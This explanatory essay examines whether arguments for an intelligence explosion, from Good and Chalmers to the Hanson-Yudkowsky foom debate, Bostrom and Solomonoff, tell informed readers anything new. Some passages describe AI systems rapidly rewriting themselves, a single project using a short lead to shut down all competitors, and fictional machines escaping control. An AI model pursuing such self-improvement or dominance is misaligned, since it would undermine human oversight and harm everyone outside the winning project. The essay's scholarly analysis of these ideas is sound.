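# Do arguments for an intelligence explosion tell us anything new?

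## The argument, and what it would mean for it to add something

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) to far beyond the human level. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor, with or without people taking part. Researchers have argued for more than half a century about whether this could happen. Since 2012 a few have also argued about the narrower question of whether the case for an intelligence explosion tells anyone anything new.

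### Good's paragraph and Chalmers's four lines

The best-known statement of the argument is in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

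Many people who quote Good's sentence leave out the condition at the end, which the blog post *Good 1964* prints in full. The machine must be "docile enough" to explain how people can keep it under control. Good also opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so the argument already included both the hope and the worry about control in 1965.

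Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "singularity" as another word for an intelligence explosion and gives names to three levels of machine. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

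1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers argues that AI will arrive by pointing to brain emulation and to evolution. He defends the step to AI+ on the grounds that people extend most technologies easily. For the step to AI++, he relies on a proportionality thesis, on which a more intelligent designer can design a proportionally more intelligent machine.

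Here, "before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" means the total of these waits. Chalmers chose these timescales to be cautious. He thought it reasonable to read "soon after" as within years, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to his critics, he says he was counting on the span of centuries to make the premises more plausible.

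A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create better ones. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war that sets technology back. Others come from motives, since people or the machines themselves might decide that an explosion would be bad and prevent the research. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial (superintelligence will come unless something prevents it). For example, if more intelligent machines turned out to be no better at designing machines, that would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

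Resource shortages are harder to classify. In 2010 Chalmers allowed that they might or might not count as defeaters, and in 2012 he listed them among the defeaters. If a shortage of computer chips counts as a defeater, then an explosion that stalls for lack of chips doesn't refute the argument, which makes its conclusion a weaker prediction.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2012 that extrapolating the long-run growth of human capacities already leads to Chalmers's conclusion. He added that the conflicts with machines Chalmers warns of are the ordinary conflicts between older and younger generations.

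### Old ideas and uninformative ones

Hanson's objection is unusual because he accepts the conclusion. He isn't complaining that the idea is old, although it is. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that others had discussed the main themes many times, and Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces them back decades further. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described machines above some critical size that could build machines more complex than themselves, in a process that could become explosive. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon surpass people. Good was already writing of an "explosion" in 1959.

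Whether an idea is old is a separate question from whether it tells an informed person anything. A philosopher who first met Good's argument in 2010, and had never considered what happens when machines design machines, learned something from it even though it was decades old. Nobody will learn anything from the forecast that phones on sale in Lisbon in 2041 will be faster than those on sale there today, although it has quite possibly never appeared in print before.

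In the blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson complains that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known". Many academics in 2010 had given superintelligence no thought, and Chalmers wrote partly to bring it to their attention. But, as the word "should" indicates, Hanson is judging the argument by what it would add for a reader who already knows how economies have grown, how machines have improved and how generations have treated one another.

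The test is stricter than it sounds, because people can have every reason to believe something without noticing it. Mathematicians learn from proofs even though theorems follow from axioms. An argument could fail Hanson's test and still be useful, either by drawing out what informed people had overlooked or by making them say exactly where they disagree. Chalmers intended the second, so that anyone who denied that an explosion would come would have to say which premise they rejected. By his own account in his 2012 reply, this partly worked. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics among his commentators, and three of them addressed the premises in detail, which helped the discussion but didn't tell us anything new about the future.

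The result of the test also depends on when someone applies it. In 1965 an informed reader could point to no machine that had helped design its successor. By 2026 leading AI companies were increasingly talking about having an AI system do more and more of the work of building the next one, as Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A reader of the business news in 2026 is therefore already familiar with much of what Good had to argue for.

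### What an argument can add

An argument can add several different things, so "it adds nothing" is too broad a verdict to be very useful. The debate over the intelligence explosion has at least one example of each kind of contribution.

- A conclusion that people did not otherwise expect: within centuries, according to Chalmers, machines could stand to the cleverest human as that human stands to a mouse.
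- A mechanism: machines that are better at designing machines will design machines that are better still at it, as Good argued.
- A speed or a date: AI that accelerates research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.
- A claim about who gains: an explosion that needs only better software would concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, argue.
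- A reason to act differently: the dangers of the loop might justify a limit on how much AI capability may rise in a month, in the view of Ord.

An argument can supply one of these, such as the mechanism, without the others. A fisherman with a tide table and an astronomer who understands the moon's pull make the same forecast for tomorrow morning, so the astronomer's knowledge would matter only if something happened to the moon. Similarly, someone who expects superintelligence because capacities have always grown and someone who expects it because AI will build AI may agree that it will arrive, but they should disagree about what would prevent it. A ban on using AI in AI research would remove the cause that Good described, but it might make little difference to a trend that rests on the general accumulation of inventions.

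Predictions with dates are the most informative and the most likely to be wrong. Chalmers lists several. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021. Neither happened, though Yudkowsky had dropped his estimate long before 2021. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's "within centuries" can't be proven wrong in this way for a long time, but it is much less informative than a date and leaves plenty of time for slower causes to produce the same result.

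Claims about who gains need detail that neither Good's paragraph nor Chalmers's four lines contain. Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. The loops have different delays, since training a new leading AI system takes about three months while building a new factory takes years. If software is enough on its own, they think the explosion would most likely start in the United States, among a small number of owners. If it also needs factories, power would spread across the wider industrial base, and countries such as China and the Gulf states would be more likely to play a large part. So an informed reader may learn something from a later, more specific version of the argument, even if not from the 2010 version.

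Chalmers suggests that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. That seems right, but someone who predicted superintelligence by extending trends would have the same reason to act. Ord's monthly limit, however, makes sense only for someone who thinks the loop could make capability jump within months.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

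Disagreements about speed in this debate are often about the shape of a curve. The simplest way to describe that shape is by doubling time, or how long a growing quantity takes to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so its doubling time gets longer as the total grows. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of a virus whose carriers double every week, so the growth rate is 100% a week whether a hundred people carry it or a million. Exponential growth can also be slow, although in everyday speech the word just means fast. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially and doubles about every seventy years. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

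Suppose that three quantities all stand at 100 in year 0 and at 200 in year 8, and that each doubling of the hyperbolic one takes half as long as the doubling before it. They reach higher levels in these years:

| Level | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | year 8 | year 8 | year 8 |
| 400 | year 24 | year 16 | year 12 |
| 800 | year 56 | year 24 | year 14 |
| 1,600 | year 120 | year 32 | year 15 |
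| 3,200 | year 248 | year 40 | year 15.5 |

The hyperbolic quantity passes every finite level before year 16, because eight years, four years, two years, one year and so on never add up to more than sixteen. This is hard to predict from early measurements. In year 4 the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the three, at about 133, compared with 141 for the exponential and 150 for the linear.

Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, uses the same pattern for an imaginary world population. It grows from 100 million in the year 1 to 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500 and 800 million in 1750, and becomes infinite before 2000. Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast also followed this pattern. He imagined AI systems that design their own computer chips, so that computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and becomes infinite within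 four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because on his definitions a machine that only thinks faster is no more intelligent.

Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve becomes infinite a singularity, a narrower meaning than Chalmers gives the word. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. People who use hyperbolic curves expect them to fit for a while and then fail. One famous curve has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to world population since the birth of Jesus, and it became infinite in 2026. But population growth peaked in 1968 at 2.1% a year, and by 2020, Roodman notes, it had fallen by half.

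Chalmers's four lines do not depend on any one of these shapes. In his detailed version of the step from AI+ to AI++, he requires each generation of machines to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount, and suggests that a hundred such steps might be enough. If the generations arrived at regular intervals of a few months, linear growth would cover the distance within decades. A reader who accepts the whole argument has reason to expect an enormous rise in machine intelligence, but still doesn't know whether each doubling will come faster than the one before.

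## The case that the argument shows something new

Defenders think most of what is new in the argument is in Chalmers's last step, from AI+ to AI++, because it is the only step where machines take over the design of machines. The two earlier steps only have to start the process, and Chalmers supports them in fairly ordinary ways.

### Getting as far as AI+

Chalmers first argues for human-level AI from brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation that behaves like a person would count as AI. Some philosophers deny that the brain works like a digital computer. Chalmers answers that AI needn't work like one either, since engineers could build artificial systems on whatever physical principles the brain uses. Others,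 such as John Searle, hold that even a perfect emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers estimated that brain cells and their connections could be simulated by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever else in the brain's structure matters, and a third for a body and surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

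Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our own existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. In response, Chalmers gave evolution a secondary role in 2012. This matters little to the dispute with Hanson, who also expects human-level machines and usually imagines them as brain emulations.

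Chalmers needs only a small improvement to get from AI to AI+. He calls a method of producing intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it so that it produces systems that are more intelligent. Having children is not extendible. Brain emulation is extendible only up to a point, because even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people have improved almost every program ever written, and Chalmers expects that they can improve learning algorithms too.

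This leaves a gap, since Chalmers's main argument for AI relies on a method that does not lead to AI+. He fills it by suggesting that emulated brains, running fast or in large clusters, would help find a method that does. The gap hardly matters in hindsight, because companies build today's leading systems by machine learning, which Chalmers listed among the extendible methods, and they have been extending it for years.

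### The chain from AI+ to AI++

The last step is a mathematical induction, a form of proof that works like a row of dominoes. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creators, who in the simplest case are people, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. The chain then runs as follows:

1. People build AI₁, which exceeds them by δ.
2. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine AI₁ can design exceeds the best machine people can design by at least δ.
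3. People designed AI₁, so the best machine they can design is at least as good as AI₁. It follows that AI₁ can design a machine, AI₂, that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ.
4. Absent defeaters, AI₁ does what it is capable of doing and builds AI₂.
5. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃ and onwards, until the gains add up to AI++.

The fixed minimum gain is essential because a series of machines can keep improving forever without becoming much more intelligent than the people who started it. If the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which rules out shrinking gains. That is true, but the definition doesn't show that machines could keep making gains of the required size, so step 2 still has to explain why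 they would.

The result also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. As one remedy, he suggests treating δ as a ratio. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and each machine is 10% more intelligent than the last, the chain needs 49 machines. That number is manageable, but there is no agreed scale on which "100 times human intelligence" has a definite meaning.

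Partly for this reason, Chalmers gives another version that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence. It needs an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers may be able to write programs that are better programmers still. It also needs an ability that people care about for other reasons, such as scientific reasoning, and that increases with the first. This version is useful because it shows how an explosion could disappoint people, since machines might become extremely good at programming but remain mediocre at making peace.

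Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-amplification. One of his answers is that small differences between designers can lead to enormous differences in what they design. He suggests that the gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing's work led to the computer, while the average person's leads to nothing of importance. He also doubts that machines would get stuck at a design that no small change improves, because an intelligent designer can recognize a promising design that is very different from the current one and move straight to it.

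The Turing example is weaker than it looks. The proportionality thesis is about the intelligence of the thing designed, and Turing's computers were far less intelligent than Turing. The example does support the vaguer claim that a little more ability can make much greater achievements possible.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody that tests the argument better. Suppose that people train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers, who reports the parody in his 2012 reply, thinks it may fail because a teacher who is 10% better can't necessarily produce teachers who are 10% better, and because pupils' brains limit how much they can learn. Defenders of the original argument therefore have to explain what designers of machines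 can do that teachers can't. The obvious answer is that designers can change the brain itself as well as what it learns.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the success of his arguments might largely depend on it. He has a fallback if the thesis fails. Even if AI+ were close to the limit of machine intelligence, speed and numbers might produce a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog.

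To do five years of work in one second, a team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times faster than people do. The real project also had to build factories and separate uranium, which takes time however fast anyone thinks. The fallback also weakens the argument's claim to be new, because Hanson himself predicts much the same thing, a world full of cheap copies of human-level minds.

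### When the researchers themselves improve

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. An AI system can use its thinking to get more computing power, run faster or improve its own algorithms, and each of these lets it do more thinking. The returns on cognitive reinvestment are how much additional thinking it gains.

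Yudkowsky explains why the size of the return matters by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The key number was k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as the products of fission decayed. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes.

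Yudkowsky then sketches how AI might turn out at different values of k. If returns are low, progress fizzles because the easy discoveries run out, and a million artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, but no single system contributes more than a small fraction of the world's research. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. If returns are high and quick, an intelligence explosion follows, because a system can immediately reinvest its gains by rewriting its software or renting more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

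The historical evidence that Yudkowsky himself lists is mixed. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. The yearly number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Better software, however, can achieve a great deal. The chess computer Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power.

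Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the one before, the later steps should have taken far longer. These gains also came from random mutation and selection, without foresight.

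This is decent evidence that better brains were not prohibitively hard to find. But Yudkowsky concedes that the selection pressure for intelligence almost certainly rose over time, so the pace may have stayed steady only because selection grew stronger. Early humans also did not design their own brains, so the fossils are not direct evidence of how fast a mind would improve if it did the designing.

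The more original part of the paper is a reason to distrust existing growth curves. They all describe what people achieved with essentially the same brains. Farming, science and computers made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to make their neurons faster. Yudkowsky compares extending these curves into a world of AI researchers to a well-known mistake in economics. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank gave up that restraint to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that a regularity may not hold when the conditions behind it change, so forecasters should model the underlying causes.

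Technology improves largely because of the researchers who work on it. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The chart projected the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. But engineers improve the chips, so faster engineers should improve them faster. Yudkowsky calculates that minds could run a million times faster than human brains without exotic hardware. In about 21 hours, such minds would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing, so it would be odd if they still needed eighteen months to develop the next chip.

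Yudkowsky is surely right that the old trend would be a poor guide if chip designers sped up. It is harder to say how far progress would depart from that trend, because chip-making also involves experiments and factories that wouldn't speed up just because the designers did. He admits that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions, all of them pointing "way up".

Yudkowsky thinks that improving the quality of minds would bring higher returns than making them larger or faster, and that adding more of them would bring the lowest returns. No number of chimpanzees can do a human scientist's work, and Garry Kasparov won a chess match against a team representing the rest of the world. Companies add researchers because they can't hire one with a brain three times the normal size. Yudkowsky therefore thinks Hanson's forecasts, which are based on copies of human minds, leave out nearly everything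 interesting. Hanson replied that he can leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible.

Yudkowsky also thinks that Good set the starting point too high by requiring a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity. A system that is very good at computer science could set off an explosion while still being bad at, say, charming people. He guesses that the threshold lies between a slightly better version of the automated design programs of 2013 and a very fast John von Neumann.

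Hanson resists all this partly because he prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means asking how similar cases turned out instead of reasoning from the details of the case at hand. This works well for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, but Yudkowsky complains that for AI, everyone picks different similar cases. Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks the arrival of farming and industry, and one online commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. Hanson objects, just as reasonably, that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and theories, and that people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to the distant future.

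### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the question about returns as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a project doubles its effort, the rate of improvement doubles if recalcitrance stays the same, but doesn't change if the remaining improvements have become twice as hard to make.

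Bostrom expects the effort to rise steeply, because a promising project will attract people and money and because the system itself will do a growing share of the work. If the system's effort on itself is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) adds the case in which recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. The two then cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

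Nobody has units for either quantity, as *Don't Fear the Reaper* also points out, so we can't use the ratio to tell which of these cases is real. It does help locate disagreements. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of passage from human level to superintelligence: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A contributor to the online discussion *superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* found Bostrom's case for the faster passages weak. Most of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as spare computers that a new system could take over, are one-off gains, so the case has to rest on an enormous rise in effort.

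### Could one small project outgrow the world?

High returns on reinvestment might benefit everyone or only one winner. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single small project could improve its AI system so quickly that it outgrew everyone else combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is their slang for the sudden takeoff.) This local explosion is the version of the argument with the most content and the most ways to be wrong, because it specifies a place, a speed and a winner.

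Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then cited the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for his own team, which would use them to build better tools again. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually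 come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting because Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more effective but left their brains as they were. He argued that in nearly all of history, whatever did the improving stayed the same while its products got better. Cats evolved by natural selection but did not redesign it, and scientists built modern science with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. He called this unchanging part a "protected meta level", and an AI system that could rewrite itself completely would not have one.

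Yudkowsky gives the example of a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so its progress plots as a straight line. If the wheelbarrow's speed depended on how far it had already gone, the line would become an exponential curve. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI would change the graph of past progress in much the same way, because the system's rate of improvement would depend on how much it had already improved. He expects such a system either to stall because it is too weak to improve itself significantly, or to improve very rapidly, and he thinks anything in between is unlikely.

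Hanson answered that if changes to the meta level matter so much, we should see signs of it in the past. The largest increases in growth rates should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found that the historical record fits this poorly. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing appeared around the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help farming. Hanson added that a system that can change anything about itself might still lack the wisdom to improve itself.

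Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought of deriving predictions of this kind, and that population and output are poor measures of how quickly designs improve. For example, if a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy, the land may support fewer wolves. That may be true, but it leaves very little to test his theory against, so Hanson's argument is stronger here. Yudkowsky is more convincing about Engelbart, whose failure is weak evidence about a tool that does the inventing itself.

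Whether the winner would take everything depends largely on how well it can keep its knowledge from competitors. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and reliance on suppliers narrow the gap. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated all the others, but farmers and industrialists gained smaller advantages, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily.

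Yudkowsky accepted the list, and in 2013 he made a similar point with other examples. Hominids kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful genes did not spread to chimpanzees. By contrast, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced.

A local explosion would therefore be most likely if there were only a few leading projects, they kept their methods secret, and their AI designs were so different that one project could not use another's improvements. Yudkowsky still leaned towards expecting one, mainly because he thought the returns would be very high. But open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared advances, which had persuaded him that a more widely shared explosion was at least thinkable.

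*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from *The Age of Em* in which Hanson restates his objections. The local scenario reminds him of a comic-book plot in which a lone genius builds a genius AI in a secret lair and it takes over the world. He gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. For example, the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, and most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He also thinks that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture, which needn't have required much difference in brains. If so, Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is much less impressive. Hanson states his reasons very briskly, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the underlying sources don't present nearly as strong a picture as he does.

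One of the fifteen reasons was that proposals for new AI architectures were becoming rare. The following year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But they published it, and competitors soon adopted it, which fits Hanson's picture of leaky information much better than the idea of a project developing AI in secret.

### What defenders say is new

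Defenders of the argument make four claims that they think a reader of economic history would not already have known:

- The loop is closed. People have always used tools to make better tools, but now the tool would do the inventing. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Yudkowsky in reserving "recursive self-improvement" for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, so a system that merely gets better at its tasks does not qualify.
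- It would be fast. Yudkowsky allows anything from seconds to years between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. Hanson expects great speed too, with the economy doubling every month to a year once emulated minds do the work, but he gets it largely from having more minds, and Yudkowsky from having better ones.
- The gap would be enormous. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and Chalmers points out that another three centuries of this would add only about 90 points. That might be enough for AI+, but it is nowhere near the distance between a mouse and a human.
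- It could happen in one place. In Yudkowsky's local scenario, a project that is only seven days ahead of its nearest rival could turn that week into a large enough lead to shut down any competitor it wished.

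## The case that its conclusion was already known

At least three of these four claims were in print by 1993, seventeen years before Chalmers's paper. The claims can still be informative, but a reader who knew the older versions may have learned little from the newer one. Hanson thinks that even without this literature, an informed person could have reached Chalmers's conclusion just by knowing how human capacities have grown.

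### Versions before Chalmers

The oldest version Chalmers mentions is Campbell's short story *The Last Evolution* (1932), in which machines build smarter machines. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, recalled a conversation about an approaching "singularity" in human history. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) gave equations for what would happen once machines joined computer research. The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed an intelligence explosion in *Mind Children* (1988), and Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made the word "singularity" widely known.

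| Claim | Early source | What later versions added |
|---|---|---|
| Machines build better machines, which build better ones again | Campbell, 1932 | Good gave a reason to expect it, and Chalmers listed the assumptions it needs |
| Technology is speeding up towards a break in human history | Von Neumann, as reported by Ulam, 1958 | Vinge named a cause, the creation of minds superior to ours |
| Machine researchers shorten the wait for the next improvement | Solomonoff, 1985 | Ord separated the size of each improvement from the time each round takes |
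| Machines that outgrow us would be our descendants | Moravec, 1988 | Hanson concluded that conflicts with them would be ordinary ones between generations |
| Machines could stand to us as we stand to animals | Vinge, 1993 | Chalmers described a chain of steps that would cover the distance |

Campbell's plot follows the loop closely. When aliens attack Earth in the twenty-sixth century, its machines pool their knowledge in a new brain called F-1, which they build in a day. F-1 builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, burning out its own generators. F-2 judges its own type superior and dissolves F-1 instead of repairing it. F-2 later makes a being of pure force, which sends the aliens home.

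Chalmers summarises Campbell's 1932 story as people designing systems that design ever smarter systems until they can win the war. He leaves out that the aliens kill everyone except two scientists before the war is won, and that the first being of force attacks the machine F-2, which has to destroy it and try again. So the story already contained both systems designing smarter systems and a failure to control the result. But Campbell gave no reason to think that this could really happen, and Good supplied one only in 1965. In the story, F-1 even needs a hint from a human scientist, whose daydream about hydrogen gives it a step it couldn't reach by logic.

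Ulam reports a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge noted that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. The remark extends a trend without naming a cause or describing a loop, so it is closer to Hanson's position than to Good's, unlike von Neumann's lectures of 1949.

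Solomonoff's paper is the most substantial of the early versions because it contains a model. In 1985 the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that machines as capable as people would one day join them. He wrote *c* for the size of the research community, counting people and machines together and starting at 1. He wrote *x* for computing power per dollar and *R* for yearly spending on machine researchers. The constant *A* is about 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. The model has two equations:

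- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. Spending on machines enlarges the community, and it buys more machines as computing gets cheaper.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. A larger community makes computing get cheaper faster.

Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*, and the squared term makes the growth hyperbolic. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, the community becomes infinite after about 11 years. If the machine researchers did not speed up the fall in prices, the same budget would make the community only about 4.3 times as large in that time. Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold very likely. Based on his guesses about prices, the 11 years could begin around 2025.

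Recent economic models of AI research rely on the same feedback from AI labour to better computing that Solomonoff described in 1985 and Moravec in 1999 and 2003, as Ord acknowledges in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. To convey what the result might feel like, Solomonoff imagined the great inventions of a century, from cars and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, all arriving in a single year. Forty years later, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote more cautiously of a century of progress in a few years.

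The same paper contains some early evidence against the loop. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

By 1993 Vinge had also made the comparison with animals. He expected superhuman minds to make the world as different from the human past as people are from lower animals, and he saw no reason why those minds would not create even more intelligent ones even faster. Like Chalmers, he distinguished intelligence from speed. A dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight. Chalmers lists a decision to prevent the research among his defeaters. Vinge had already doubted that laws could stop the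 process, because automation gives its owners such an advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

### What Chalmers said his paper was for

Chalmers knew most of this. As a graduate student in the early 1990s, he felt that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, though he had certainly come across Moravec's book. In his 2012 reply, he complained that the earlier discussions took place "often in non-academic forums and often in non-rigorous ways". So he wanted to add rigour as well as reach academics.

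He did reach them, since the commentators included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers, but this is no answer to Hanson.

A better answer is that Chalmers made the argument more rigorous. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers replaced that word with a premise that someone can deny, the proportionality thesis, and with a minimum size for each step. None of the five earlier versions has anything like this. Solomonoff's equations are more exact, but they describe the number of machine researchers and the cost of running them, so they leave open whether a better researcher can build one that is better still. But Chalmers's precision doesn't give much reason to expect superintelligence sooner, or with more confidence, than Solomonoff or Vinge did.

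Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who are among those modeling the explosion today, readily acknowledge in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the concept "is not new". They credit it to Good and then discuss how it might affect the economy.

### Hanson's trend objection

Hanson made his objection in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), one of the commentaries on Chalmers's paper. He begins by observing that human capacities have grown for about a million years because useful innovations have accumulated, first in our genes and later in our culture, tools and surroundings. Many of these capacities are mental, such as calculating, inferring and summarising. We call a person, a team or a nation intelligent when it does well across a wide range of mental tasks, and by that standard human civilisation has become far more intelligent.

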